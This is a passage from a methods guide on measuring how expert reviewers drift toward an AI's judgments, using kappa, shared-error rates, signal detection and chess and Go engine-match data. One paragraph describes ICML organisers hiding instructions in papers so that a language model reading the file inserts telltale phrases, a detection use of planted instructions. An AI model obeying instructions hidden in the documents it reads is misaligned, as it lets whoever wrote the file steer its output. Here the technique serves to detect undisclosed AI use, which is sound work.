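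Hospitals will usually want the newest version for patient care, so the frozen copy is only for measurement. When an update arrives, researchers should run both versions on the same cases and compare each version's answers with the reviewers' earlier and later judgments. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses the same logic to compare versions of AI judges, giving them identical items and information so that any gap in their scores comes from the version change. The invented figures below show agreement on a set of anchor cases in three situations.

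| What changed | Earlier judgments, old version | Earlier judgments, new version | Later judgments, old version | Later judgments, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 80% | 86% | 80% | 86% |
| Only the reviewers | 80% | 80% | 86% | 86% |
| Both | 80% | 83% | 83% | 86% |

A hospital that compared its reviewers with the AI version in use at the time would see agreement rise from 80% to 86% in all three situations. Comparing the reviewers' earlier and later judgments with the old version shows how far the reviewers moved toward it. Comparing the old and new versions with the earlier judgments shows how far the AI moved toward the reviewers.

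The comparison fails if the new version's training data included the anchor cases and the reviewers' answers, since the model could then match the earlier judgments because it had memorised them. Reviewers who have spent months with the new version may also drift toward it and away from the old one, so researchers should report results for both versions. For comparison, they can run the same cases at the same time through models that the reviewers have never used.

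### Making sure that unaided work is unaided

If reviewers secretly consult an AI during a test, the study measures reliance instead of drift. Peer review in machine learning shows how common this can be. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where some reviewers were banned from using language models and others could use them for limited help. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified 47.8% of the sampled reviews for papers under the ban as AI-generated or mixed, compared with 63% for papers under the permissive policy.

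*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram's makers that about 21% of reviews at another conference, ICLR 2026, were fully AI-generated. That figure leaves out mixed reviews, so it can't be compared directly with the ICML results.

Other checks at ICML gave much lower figures. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. The organisers also hid instructions in the papers so that a model given the file would put two unusual phrases in its review. This test flagged about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, but it could catch only people who gave the file to a model and left both phrases in. The detector probably overcounts AI-written reviews, since Kim and colleagues cite research in which such programs often classified human reviews as AI-written when a model had only polished the wording. The true share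 is uncertain but surely well above 1.5%. Papers received nearly the same average scores under the two policies, so the scores would not have revealed the AI use.

Even a minority of reviewers secretly using AI could distort a drift study. Suppose reviewers match the AI on 80% of cases when they work alone. If 22.5% of them began copying the same AI's answer on every case, the panel's agreement with the AI would rise to 84.5%. This false rise would be larger if the reviewers' initial agreement with the AI were lower.

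The most reliable protection is a supervised session on the researchers' own computers, with phones outside the room. Trattner advises stating which other resources participants may use, because a specialist who normally looks things up may judge differently without them. The ICML ban made an exception for accidental AI use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. A drift study shouldn't make that exception, because a search engine may display an AI-written answer above its results. Researchers can supply offline copies of guidelines and reference works instead. They should also schedule each session about the same length of time after reviewers last worked with the AI, so that they don't mistake the effect of a recent work shift with the software for a lasting change.

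Some studies have to use remote sessions or decisions made in ordinary work. Logs help detect AI use in these studies, but a log on a work computer misses a question typed into a phone. Instructions hidden in the case file catch only reviewers who give the file to a model, not those who describe the case in their own words. It is also worth asking reviewers after each session whether they used AI and promising that they won't be punished for admitting it. Trattner recommends recording the checks and their limits.

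He also warns that excluding people who fail such checks can change the group under study. The reviewers who consult AI in secret may be those who use it most and have drifted furthest, so dropping them could make the panel look more independent than it is. Researchers should report the result for everyone first, then without the reviewers known to have consulted AI in secret. The test allows private use between sessions, but researchers should record that too because it counts as exposure.

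Reviewers may also behave differently if they know that researchers will compare them with an AI. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* warns that clinicians working alongside an AI may feel pressure to outperform it or may rely on it too much. In a drift study, a reviewer might disagree with the answer she expects from the AI to prove her independence. Researchers can't hide the purpose of the study from people whose consent they need, but they can give the same explanation at every date and not reveal which cases the AI gets wrong.

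## Scoring agreement with AI answers the reviewers have not seen

The simplest way to compare the reviewers' judgments with the stored AI answers is raw agreement, the share of cases on which they match. It can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, but it also rises when reviewers become more accurate, because reviewers and an AI that are both usually right will usually agree. People also tend to read too much into agreement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes correlation neglect, the mistake of treating agreement between two sources as independent confirmation when they rely on overlapping information.

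The AI's input must also exclude the reviewers' answers. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a clinical trial, in which a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first. Running the AI on patient notes that already contain a doctor's opinion would therefore inflate the measured agreement.

### Allowing for accuracy

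Suppose that each case has two possible answers, such as "benign" and "malignant", and that reviewers are right on a share h of the cases and the AI on a share a. If their errors are independent, both are right on ha of the cases and both are wrong on (1 − h)(1 − a). With only two options, two wrong answers must be the same answer, so both kinds of case count as agreement:

expected agreement = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)

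Error consistency is the agreement above this level, as a share of the most there could be:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Error consistency is 0 when two judges' errors overlap as much as independence predicts, negative when they overlap less, and 1 when both judges are right and wrong on exactly the same cases. The formula is the same as for Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic for comparing human raters, so researchers often call the result kappa.

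The invented figures below are counts per 1,000 cases for a panel in two successive years. The AI is right on 90% of cases in both years.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' accuracy | 80% | 88% |
| Both right | 730 | 820 |
| Only the AI right | 170 | 80 |
| Only the reviewers right | 70 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 40 |
| Observed agreement | 76% | 86% |
| Expected agreement | 74% | 80.4% |
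| Kappa | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Share of the AI's errors that reviewers repeat | 30% | 40% |
| The same share if errors were independent | 20% | 12% |

Agreement rises by ten points. Because the reviewers became more accurate, the agreement expected from accuracy alone rises by 6.4 points, from 74% to 80.4%, so most of the increase isn't evidence of drift. Accuracy doesn't explain the other 3.6 points, which raise kappa from 0.08 to 0.29.

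The shared-error rate, which is the share of the AI's errors that reviewers repeat, is easier to interpret. It should fall as reviewers become more accurate, and it would have fallen from 20% to 12% if their errors were independent of the AI's. Instead, it rises from 30% to 40%. The panel makes 80 fewer errors per 1,000 cases than in year one, but it has become a worse check on the AI because it catches only 60 of the AI's 100 errors, down from 70.

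Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa by imagining a judge who copies another's answers on some share of cases and answers independently on the rest. If the two judges are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied. Otherwise, kappa has to be adjusted to get that share, which is 11% for year one of the example and 31% for year two. Subtracting the reviewers' error rate on cases the AI gets right from their error rate on cases it gets wrong gives the same figures. Reviewers can't copy answers they haven't seen, but the copying share gives a sense of how large the overlap is.

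### High kappa without exposure

Error consistency comes from research on vision. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) tested whether image-recognition networks use the same strategies as people by comparing how both sorted the same pictures into 16 categories. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.33, while people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, had only 0.07. The kappa between ResNet-50 and a network built to resemble the brain was 0.71.

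Later networks were much more accurate, but their errors were not always more like people's. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 19 people and a large set of models on heavily distorted pictures. The best models matched or beat the best people, but kappa between people and models still ranged from about 0 to 0.4.

Some recent models make errors much more like people's. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared how 45 models and ten people named objects from 80 black silhouettes. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.49. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.59 with the group, while Claude Sonnet 5 had only 0.32, although it named more objects correctly than Opus 4.6 (82.5% against 77.5%). The human answers came from a study published in 2019, before either model existed, so exposure to the models cannot explain any of this agreement.

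In the judgments that Shi and colleagues collected on AI oversight questions, unaided people also tended to get the same questions wrong as Sonnet. Committees of these people were wrong on 37.5% of all the questions but on 63% of those that Sonnet got wrong. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, kappa between the committees and Sonnet was about 0.39. A panel with a kappa of 0.4 may therefore never have used the AI, so drift studies need to look for a change in kappa instead of a high value at one date.

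### When kappa rises without influence

Kappa between reviewers and an AI can be high even if the AI has not influenced the reviewers, because some cases are harder than others for everyone. Athreya and Malladi show that kappa is a rescaled covariance between a model's correctness on each item and the share of people who get that item right, so it measures whether models and people tend to get the same items wrong. Amoei and colleagues cite a mammography study in which lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI.

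Differences in case difficulty alone could produce the example's year-one figures. Suppose half the cases are easy, and the AI is always right on them while reviewers are right 90% of the time. On the other half, the AI is right 80% of the time and reviewers 70%. If errors are independent within each half, reviewers and the AI are both wrong on 30 cases in 1,000. That gives a kappa of 0.08 and a shared-error rate of 30%, as in the table.

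If the reviewers stop making mistakes on the easy cases but do no better or worse on the hard ones, their accuracy rises to 85% and kappa to 0.14, although nothing has drawn them toward the AI. The shared-error rate stays at 30%, because all the AI's errors are on hard cases. On a fixed set of anchor cases, this rate can rise only if reviewers now make some of the AI's errors that they used to avoid. The shared-error rate is therefore a better main measure of drift than kappa, and shared errors can also help investigate what caused the drift.

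Accuracy limits how high kappa can go. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two judges with accuracies h and a can agree on at most 1 − |h − a| of the cases, since the more accurate judge must be right on some cases that the other gets wrong. In year one of the example, this caps agreement at 90% and kappa at 0.62. In year two, when the reviewers are almost as accurate as the AI, the caps are 98% and 0.90. The higher cap doesn't explain the increase in kappa, because kappa also rises as a share of its maximum, from about an eighth to about a third.

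Kappa also depends on the share of cases the AI gets wrong. If researchers gave the same panel a set in which the AI was wrong half the time, and the reviewers' error rates on each kind of case stayed the same, kappa would be 0.11 in year one and 0.31 in year two. These values equal the copying shares, so kappa is easier to interpret on such a set. But a kappa from an ordinary sample in one year is not comparable with a kappa from a set with many AI errors in the next.

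### How many cases and how many reviewers

All these scores are noisy. Klein and colleagues calculated that even with 400 cases, the 95% confidence interval around kappa is about 0.2 wide, almost as large as the whole rise in the example. They recommend at least 1,000 cases per judge, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. When a judge makes very few errors, there is little overlap to measure, and kappa tends to be too low.

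The test that Amoei and colleagues suggest for hospitals shows how many cases this can require. A hospital would reject a model if the model and the doctors were both wrong on more than 1.2 times as many cases as independence predicts. At the error rates in their example, even a model and doctors with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, because the estimate would usually be too uncertain. With 20,000 cases, they would pass 60%.

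The shared-error rate is noisy too, because only cases the AI gets wrong count toward it. If the AI gets 100 of each year's 1,000 new cases wrong, one reviewer's rate could differ by ten percentage points or more between years about one time in seven by chance. Few specialists will judge 1,000 cases in supervised sessions, which is another reason to add cases the AI is known to get wrong. Amoei and colleagues also advise a stricter limit on shared errors in cases where a mistake could cause serious harm. Researchers should report those cases separately, because a low overall rate could hide several dangerous errors.

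If researchers score a panel's majority vote, the panel must be the same size each year. Shi and colleagues learned this when older data left them with about seven answers per question from unaided people on one dataset, but only about three from people with AI help. The larger panels were more accurate simply because more people voted, which reversed the apparent effect of the help. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority vote of three reviewers is right in 90% of cases and that of seven in 97%, so moving from three to seven would raise expected agreement with a 90% accurate AI by almost six percentage points.

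The format of the answers can also bias a comparison. On another dataset, Shi and colleagues' software at first discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers but almost none from one of the groups with help, because people working unaided had typed answers in a format it didn't recognise. A drift study that changed its answer form between years could have the same problem.

Each reviewer's later score should also be compared with their own earlier one, because people differ a great deal to begin with. Among the ten people in the silhouette experiment, kappa for a single pair ranged from 0.15 to 0.81.

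### More than two possible answers

A doctor choosing between four diagnoses can be wrong in three ways. Error consistency considers only whether each judge was right, so it counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they are different. Goel and colleagues correct this by counting only identical answers as agreement. They also adjust the expected level for k options:

expected agreement = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a) / (k − 1)

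With four options and the accuracies from year one, expected agreement is 72.7%. Suppose the reviewers and the AI are both wrong on 30 cases in 1,000, as before. If they give the same wrong answer on 10 of these, the corrected score is 0.05, and if they do so on 27, it is 0.11. Error consistency is 0.08 in both situations. The distinction matters in a drift study because a reviewer moves closer to the AI by starting to give its wrong answer, but not by making a different mistake on the same case.

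The formula assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the options, but some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models agreed on wrong answers far more often than the one time in three expected if they chose randomly among three wrong options. People who have never used an AI may be drawn to the same wrong options.

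A better baseline is how often the judge gives that particular wrong answer anyway. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the most confident errors of a cheaper grading model and found that language models gave the same wrong rating in 96.0% of their verdicts on those items. The baseline, each language model's rate of giving that rating on other items with the same criterion and the same correct rating, was 50.3%. In a drift study, a doctor who already calls a quarter of pneumonias "bronchitis" will match about a quarter of the AI's errors of that kind even if the AI has not influenced her.

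Some wrong answers are also further from the AI's than others, and in chess an engine can put a value on every possible move.

### Ratings and probabilities

Many reviewers give a rating or a probability instead of choosing from a list. Converting these to yes or no loses information. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models that assign an answer probabilities of 49% and 51%. With a cut-off at 50%, they count as disagreeing completely, while models at 99% and 51% count as agreeing, even though the first pair is 2 points apart and the second is 48. For ratings and probabilities, it is better to measure the distance between the two judgments.

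Suppose the AI puts the probability of cancer at 70%, and a reviewer says 50% in year one and 60% in year two. She has moved from 20 points away to 10. If x₁ and x₂ are the reviewer's two answers and y is the AI's, then:

change in distance = |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − y|

The result is −10 points, and a negative value means that the reviewer has moved closer.

The average distance between a reviewer's answers and the AI's can fall even if the reviewer has not been drawn toward the AI. For example, a reviewer's answers might be scattered about 10 points above and below the AI's. If she becomes more consistent and the scatter shrinks to 5 points, the average distance halves although her average answer hasn't changed. The measure can also miss a large shift. A reviewer who goes from 60% to 78% when the AI's answer is 70% has moved 18 points in the AI's direction, but the distance has fallen by only 2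 points.

Distance also doesn't show whether a reviewer is stricter or more lenient than the AI. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that most language-model ratings of the strength of scientific evidence were within one level of the experts' consensus. That is a useful measure of closeness, but it doesn't show whether the models were stricter or more lenient than the experts. If a whole panel became one level more lenient, members who had been one level stricter than the AI would match it, and members who had been one level more lenient would be two levels away.

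Researchers therefore also need a signed measure that counts movement toward the AI's side as positive and movement away from it as negative. A 10-point rise scores +10 if the AI's answer was above the reviewer's starting point and −10 if it was below. Averaging the gap between reviewer and AI would not work, because an AI that is too high on some cases and too low on others would pull reviewers in both directions, and the changes would cancel.

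The reviewer's starting point should come from a separate earlier judgment, not from the first of the two answers being compared. Otherwise, if her first answer happened to be unusually low, the AI's answer would look higher by comparison, and her return to her normal level would look like drift toward the AI.

Counting identical ratings can also miss errors in the same direction. On one set of cases in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the language models got all 36 verdicts wrong in the same direction as the grading model, but 20 of their ratings were further from the correct one than the grading model's. A count of identical ratings would treat those 20 as disagreements.

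As with agreement, movement toward the AI may be movement toward the truth. The two are easiest to tell apart when the AI's answer and the correct answer lie on opposite sides of the reviewer's starting point. If the reviewer started at 50%, the AI's answer is 70% and the correct figure is 30%, moving toward the AI makes her less accurate.

### When the threshold for "yes" moves

Reviewers can also change how much evidence they require before saying "yes". Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates this threshold from the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. It uses the hit rate H, the share of diseased patients the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of healthy patients she flags:

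sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the reviewer distinguishes the cases better, and a lower c means she says "yes" more readily.

Suppose half of 1,000 patients have a disease. In year one, reviewers flag 70% of the diseased patients and 10% of the healthy ones. In year two, they flag 90% and 30%. Their accuracy is 80% and their d′ is 1.81 in both years, but c falls from 0.38 to −0.38. They now miss 50 diseased patients instead of 150, and they wrongly flag 150 healthy ones instead of 50.

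This shift can look like drift toward the AI. Suppose the AI also has a low threshold, flagging 98% of diseased patients and 18% of healthy ones, which makes it 90% accurate. Even if its errors are independent of the reviewers' within each group, agreement rises from 72.4% to 75.6% and the shared-error rate from 12% to 28%. The reviewers may have picked up the AI's low threshold, or a new head of department may have told them to be more careful not to miss disease.

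Researchers can detect this by scoring the AI's false alarms and misses separately. In the example, reviewers repeat 30% of the AI's false alarms in year two, but they also wrongly flag 30% of healthy patients overall. They are no more likely to flag a healthy patient when the AI did, so the lower threshold accounts for the whole change. If they had repeated 50% of the AI's false alarms, the threshold could explain only part of the change.

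*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found threshold shifts of this kind in an experiment with AI advice, without a clear change in accuracy. The 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and were asked whether a given theme was present. The sets included words that suggested false themes. Participants did ten training trials with feedback and ten test trials without it. They were randomly assigned to five groups. One had no AI, one saw a yes-or-no recommendation, one saw a recommendation with an explanation, one saw a recommendation with a tool for exploring alternatives, and one could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. The AI's answers came from GPT-4 and were right 70% of the time.

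The threshold c was significantly lower than in the group without AI for people given a plain recommendation (by 0.19), a recommendation with an explanation (0.34) or a recommendation with the exploration tool (0.21). For people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, it was 0.09 lower, which could be due to chance. Between training and testing, the threshold fell significantly in the groups with a plain or explained recommendation, but not in the group without AI or the one that only explored the evidence. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups.

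The evidence that recommendations caused the shift is fairly good, because participants were randomly assigned to groups. Support is weaker for the claim that exploring the evidence avoids the problem, because the thresholds of the group that did this and the group that got plain recommendations differed by only about 0.10, with a standard error of 0.06 on each group's estimate. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their participants were lay people who differed in how much they knew about the task, not professional reviewers.

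The experiment did not test people alone after they had used the AI, so the lower thresholds could reflect reliance that would disappear once the recommendations were removed. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people called a growing share of groups of faces sad in the answers they gave before seeing the AI's, which suggests that thresholds can shift in unaided judgments too. To test this in specialists, researchers would calculate c from unaided sessions before and after months of work with the AI, with enough diseased and healthy cases to estimate both rates well.

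## Engine-match rates and what they can show

Chess and Go players have worked with AI stronger than themselves for longer than most other experts have. They study with programs called engines, which choose a move and estimate who is winning, but they compete without them. Tournaments record every move, so researchers can study decades of unaided decisions, including many from before strong engines existed.

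The simplest measure is the engine-match rate, the share of a player's moves that equal the engine's first choice in the same position. To compute it, researchers take a recorded game, run the engine on each position where the player had to move, and compare its first choice with the player's move. If 18 of 40 moves match, the rate is 45%. Researchers can do this years after the game.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) provide a baseline for ordinary chess in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They compared engines' moves with those of players on Lichess, a free site where the average rating is about 1500. They used roughly 500,000 positions for each of nine levels, from 1100 to 1900. Strong versions of Leela, an open-source engine, matched 40% to 46% of the players' moves. The players' level made little difference, and one version matched 40% of moves whether the players were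 rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. A rate of 45% is therefore no sign that someone is a strong player or has studied with an engine. These rates also can't serve as a baseline for people without exposure to engines, because the players could already use engines at home.

Leela learned by playing against itself. Maia, a model trained on human games, matched 46% to 53% of human players' moves. Medical AI systems that learn from human labels may likewise match reviewers often from the start.

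### Settings that change the rate

Engines disagree with one another about as often as they disagree with people. Even a single engine changes its choice when it has more time to search possible continuations. *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) compared the first choices of four versions of the Go engine KataGo before and after a long search. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), a paper on predicting human moves, ran the chess engine Stockfish at two search depths on positions from very strong players' games.

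| Comparison | Same choice | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish at depth 5 and players rated 1900 | 35% | McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg |
| Stockfish at depth 15 and players rated 1900 | 41% | McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg |
| Strongest Leela tested and players rated 1900 | 46% | McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg |
| Strongest Leela tested and Stockfish at depth 15 | 47% | McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg |
| Stockfish at depth 14 and at depth 21 | 68% | Carlson |
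| KataGo with and without search, four Go games | 53–64% | Egri-Nagy and Törmänen |

Changing Stockfish's depth from 5 to 15 raises the match rate for the same human moves by about six percentage points. Counts in Carlson's paper imply that Go professionals matched a KataGo search on 33% of moves in 2014–15 and 36% in 2025. The games and engines differ, but a change of settings could produce a larger shift than the one seen over a decade in which AI transformed how professionals train. Researchers should therefore keep the search depth fixed as well as the engine version. They should also repeat the analysis with a second engine. If the rate rises only for the engine the players studied with, that engine's influence is a more likely explanation than general improvement.

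The match rate also depends on the mix of positions. In a forced position, only one move is any good, and it is often obvious, such as recapturing a piece. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that match rates rose as the gap in quality between the best and second-best moves widened. Suppose players match the engine on 90% of forced positions and 30% of the others. If the share of forced positions rises from 30% to 40%, the overall match rate rises from 48% to 54%, even though nobody has changed how they play.

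In some positions, several moves may be almost equally good, and a small change in the search can alter which one the engine ranks first. Choosing the second-best of two near-equal moves then counts as a mismatch, just as a blunder does. Researchers can count any move within a small margin of the best as a match, but that measures whether the player chose well, not whether she chose as the engine does. A drift study can use near-equal moves as it would use cases with no settled answer, if the engine picks the same move each time it is run.

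Opening moves may not be unaided judgments. Strong players memorise openings, often with an engine's help, so a player may have already seen the engine's answer to that exact position. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg dropped each player's first five moves for this reason, along with moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock. But openings may also be where players learn most from AI, so it is better to report them separately than to discard them.

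Researchers also need to decide how to treat positions where one side has almost won. Many Go engines maximise their chance of winning, so once they are far ahead they give up points to play safe, which can greatly affect their measured quality. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, counted a move as an error if it lost at least three points compared with KataGo's choice. Over whole games, tournament programs erred on 21% of moves and human professionals on 5%. When the researchers cut off each game once either side's chance of winning passed 90%, the programs' rate fell to 2.1% and the professionals' to 4.4%.

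### The Human-AI Gap

A match rate treats every mismatch alike. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, proposed a measure that also counts how much worse the human's move was. They called it the Human-AI Gap:

gap = V(engine's move) − V(human's move)

V is the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning after a move. Suppose V is 54% after the engine's own move, 53% after Anna's and 40% after Ben's. Neither player chose the engine's move, but Anna's gap is 1 percentage point and Ben's is 14. If a player makes the engine's move, the gap is zero.

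Shin and colleagues used Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, to apply the measure to about 1.36 million moves by 357 Korean professionals in games from January 2014 to March 2020. On average, a move lowered the player's chance of winning by about 3.5 percentage points. The researchers compared three periods: before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, from then until the release of Leela Zero in October 2017, and after that release.

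The gap barely changed after AlphaGo's victory. After open-source engines appeared, it narrowed markedly in the first 50 moves of a game, but not from move 51 to move 140. Averaging over whole games would have diluted this change, which may partly explain why the match rates from Carlson's counts rose so little.

South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group, because some professionals were serving when the engines became available and had little chance to study with them for at least six months. After October 2017, the gap in the first 50 moves fell by 0.28 percentage points more for players with access than for those in service. Service itself had no significant effect on the decisions of players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo. This comparison is good evidence that access to engines improved professionals' openings.

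Shin and colleagues go further and argue that players learned because they could see the engines' reasoning. AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves, while later tools also showed the alternatives an engine had evaluated and the estimated chance of winning after each. This explanation is plausible, but the new tools also let players analyse any position from their own games as often as they liked, so practice alone could account for the improvement. The comparison with players in service doesn't show which explanation is right. The estimated effect of access before October 2017 was 0.08 points, and by a rough calculation the difference between 0.08 and 0.28 could be due to chance.

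### Why a smaller gap does not reveal its cause

A smaller gap means players chose moves the engine rates more highly. They may have understood why those moves are good, memorised them, improved through ordinary practice, or even consulted the engine during the game.

Shin and colleagues' second study shows this last possibility. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional used an AI program during an online match against a top player, as she later confessed. Over the first 50 moves, her average gap was 1.02 percentage points in that match and 2.35 in her other 51 professional games. The measure detected the cheating, but months of honest study could have produced a drop of the same size. Unaided play can also be mistaken for cheating. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen cite chess research in which engine analysis would have classed some historic games as cheating, although the players could not have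 had an engine.

Shin and colleagues scored the moves with Leela Zero, whose release also marked the start of the period in which players began studying with such programs. If players picked up one of its mistaken preferences, the gap would shrink even though their moves were no better. Winners had a smaller average gap than losers (3.43 points versus 3.88), so the measure has some connection with winning, but that doesn't rule out an error that players and the engine share in particular positions.

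A study of drift should look for positions that the engine misjudges. Cerioli and colleagues note that neural-network engines can systematically misjudge certain arrangements of stones. Researchers could find such positions using human analysis or a different kind of engine, then check whether players who studied with the faulty engine have started to misjudge them in the same way. An average over all positions could hide these errors if the players had genuinely improved elsewhere.

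Players also don't face the same positions every year. If they study an opening with an engine and then play it more often, they will spend more time in familiar positions, and their average gap may fall even if they handle unfamiliar positions the same way as before. Tournament records contain few true anchor cases, apart from common openings that players have probably memorised.

### A change that began before AlphaGo

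In October 2026, Cerioli and colleagues published a study of professional Go from 1980 to 2026. They measured "strategic tension", roughly how far the outcome in one part of the board depends on what happens in the others. They used KataGo to predict who would control each point, then added stones at random and recorded which groups and contested areas gained or lost together. Strong links among many areas produced a high score.

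Professionals' games had higher tension after 2016 than from 2000 to 2015, which brought them closer to Leela Zero's games. The researchers conclude that players learned this style from AI. They note that general improvement is an unlikely explanation, because tension falls among amateurs as skill rises.

The timing fits their conclusion less well. Tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007 and began rising around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level. Cerioli and colleagues link the early rise to programs such as Crazy Stone, which appeared around 2006. But those programs could not yet beat top professionals, so it is unclear why professionals would have copied them. The sharp rise around 2016 is better evidence of AI influence. It also fits the earlier study *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to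 superhuman AI*, in which, according to Cerioli and colleagues, professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo. Still, the tension study has no comparison group of players without access to engines, so its evidence is weaker than the evidence from military service.

Other records also show upward trends that predate the engines used for comparison. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a replay of 300 years of Go games in which agreement between human moves and a modern engine rose long before the engine existed, then climbed steeply from 2017. In chess, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, examined 11.6 million decisions from leading players' games between 1985 and 2021. The top 20 players' match rate with Stockfish began rising in the mid to late 1990s and levelled off in the early 2010s. The researchers found no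 clear jump when neural-network engines arrived later that decade. However, they excluded the first ten moves of each game, so they could have missed a change confined to openings.

An existing trend can easily be mistaken for an effect of AI. Suppose a panel's match rate was already rising by half a point a year. The average for the four years after the AI's arrival would be two points higher than for the four years before, even if the AI had no effect. Researchers should therefore collect several years of earlier decisions and test whether the rate rose faster than it would have if the old trend had continued. A comparison group can also help by revealing other changes that happened around the time the AI arrived.

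Cerioli and colleagues' simpler measures gave a different result from tension. A mixed group of tournament programs played farther from the previous move, closer to the edge and less often in contact with enemy stones than professionals did. After 2016, professionals shifted slightly in the opposite direction on all three measures. Leela Zero was already close to human players on these measures, so professionals had little room to move toward it. Whether professionals came to play "like AI" therefore depends on which habit is measured and which program they are compared with.

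Even the tension score is ambiguous by itself. Beginners' games scored higher than games of random moves, which scored higher than professional games, so the rise in professionals' tension brought them closer to beginners as well as to engines. The researchers also had to measure the distance between moves and the number of captured stones to tell these kinds of play apart. Researchers studying reviewers could almost certainly find an index that had moved toward the AI if they tried a dozen. To avoid this, they should choose a few indices before seeing the results, check that the AI and the reviewers differ on them at the start, and report every one.

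### What other fields would need

Shin and colleagues suggest using their measure in medicine. To do so, a hospital would need to record each decision and everything the doctor knew when making it. A Go position contains all the information relevant to the next move, but a scan does not include what the patient told the doctor. If the doctor changed her mind because of that conversation and the AI saw only the scan, they disagree because they had different information, not because their judgment differs.

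The doctor and the AI must also choose from the same options. A radiologist deciding whether to recall a patient for more tests has only two, so random guesses would match the AI's answers half the time. A match rate of 45%, which is ordinary in chess, would be lower than random guessing would produce. The rate therefore needs the correction for accuracy and chance described earlier. Review work has one advantage over games, because researchers can give every reviewer the same cases instead of taking whatever positions arise.

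Measuring the gap requires an AI that can put a value on each option, and such AIs are harder to find. In Go, everyone agrees that the aim is to win. In medicine, a diagnostic model may estimate a 10% chance of cancer, but that doesn't settle whether to do a biopsy. Suppose an unnecessary biopsy counts as 1 unit of harm. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad, the expected harm is 2 without a biopsy and 0.9 with one, so a biopsy is the better choice. If missing a cancer is only 5 times as bad, the expected harm is 0.5 without a biopsy and still 0.9 with one, so it's better not to do it. The same decision can therefore have a gap of zero or a large one, depending on a value judgment that the researchers have to make.

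The gap measures a reviewer's quality only if the AI's estimates are also better than the reviewer's. Go engines are so much stronger than people that their estimates are a reasonable standard in most positions. But reviewers are often needed because the AI is not that reliable. If it misses a tumour, a reviewer who spots the tumour has a large gap, and one who also misses it has a gap of zero. Confirmed outcomes are a safer basis for judging quality, and the match rate can be kept as a separate measure of closeness to the AI.

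Grading and code review meet these conditions only in part. Markers and an AI can use the same scale, but an essay has no final result, as a game of Go does, so the AI's judgment of a mark is only another opinion. In code review, a decision to approve or reject a change is easy to compare with an AI's, and later tests or failures may show which was right. But most of a reviewer's work is writing comments, which can raise any problem in any words, so there is no fixed list from which an engine could pick a first choice.

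## Measuring style and diversity in written reviews

Researchers can calculate indices from the text of written reviews, where they can't count matches with an AI's first choice. Style indices measure how closely a reviewer's prose resembles the AI's, and diversity indices measure how closely reviewers' prose resembles that of other reviewers. These indices are easy to compute for thousands of documents, but they can easily be mistaken for measures of judgment.

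### Resemblance to AI prose

The simplest style index is the rate at which someone uses words that AI models overuse, such as "delve". To find such words, Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, took sentences from news published before ChatGPT and gave the first half of each to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Juzek then compared the model's continuations with the journalists' own second halves and scored each word:

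overuse = ln (model's rate / human rate)

In 100,000 English sentences, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 continuations and the journalists in 16. After a small correction for rare words, the model's rate is about 314 times the journalists', which gives a score of 5.75.

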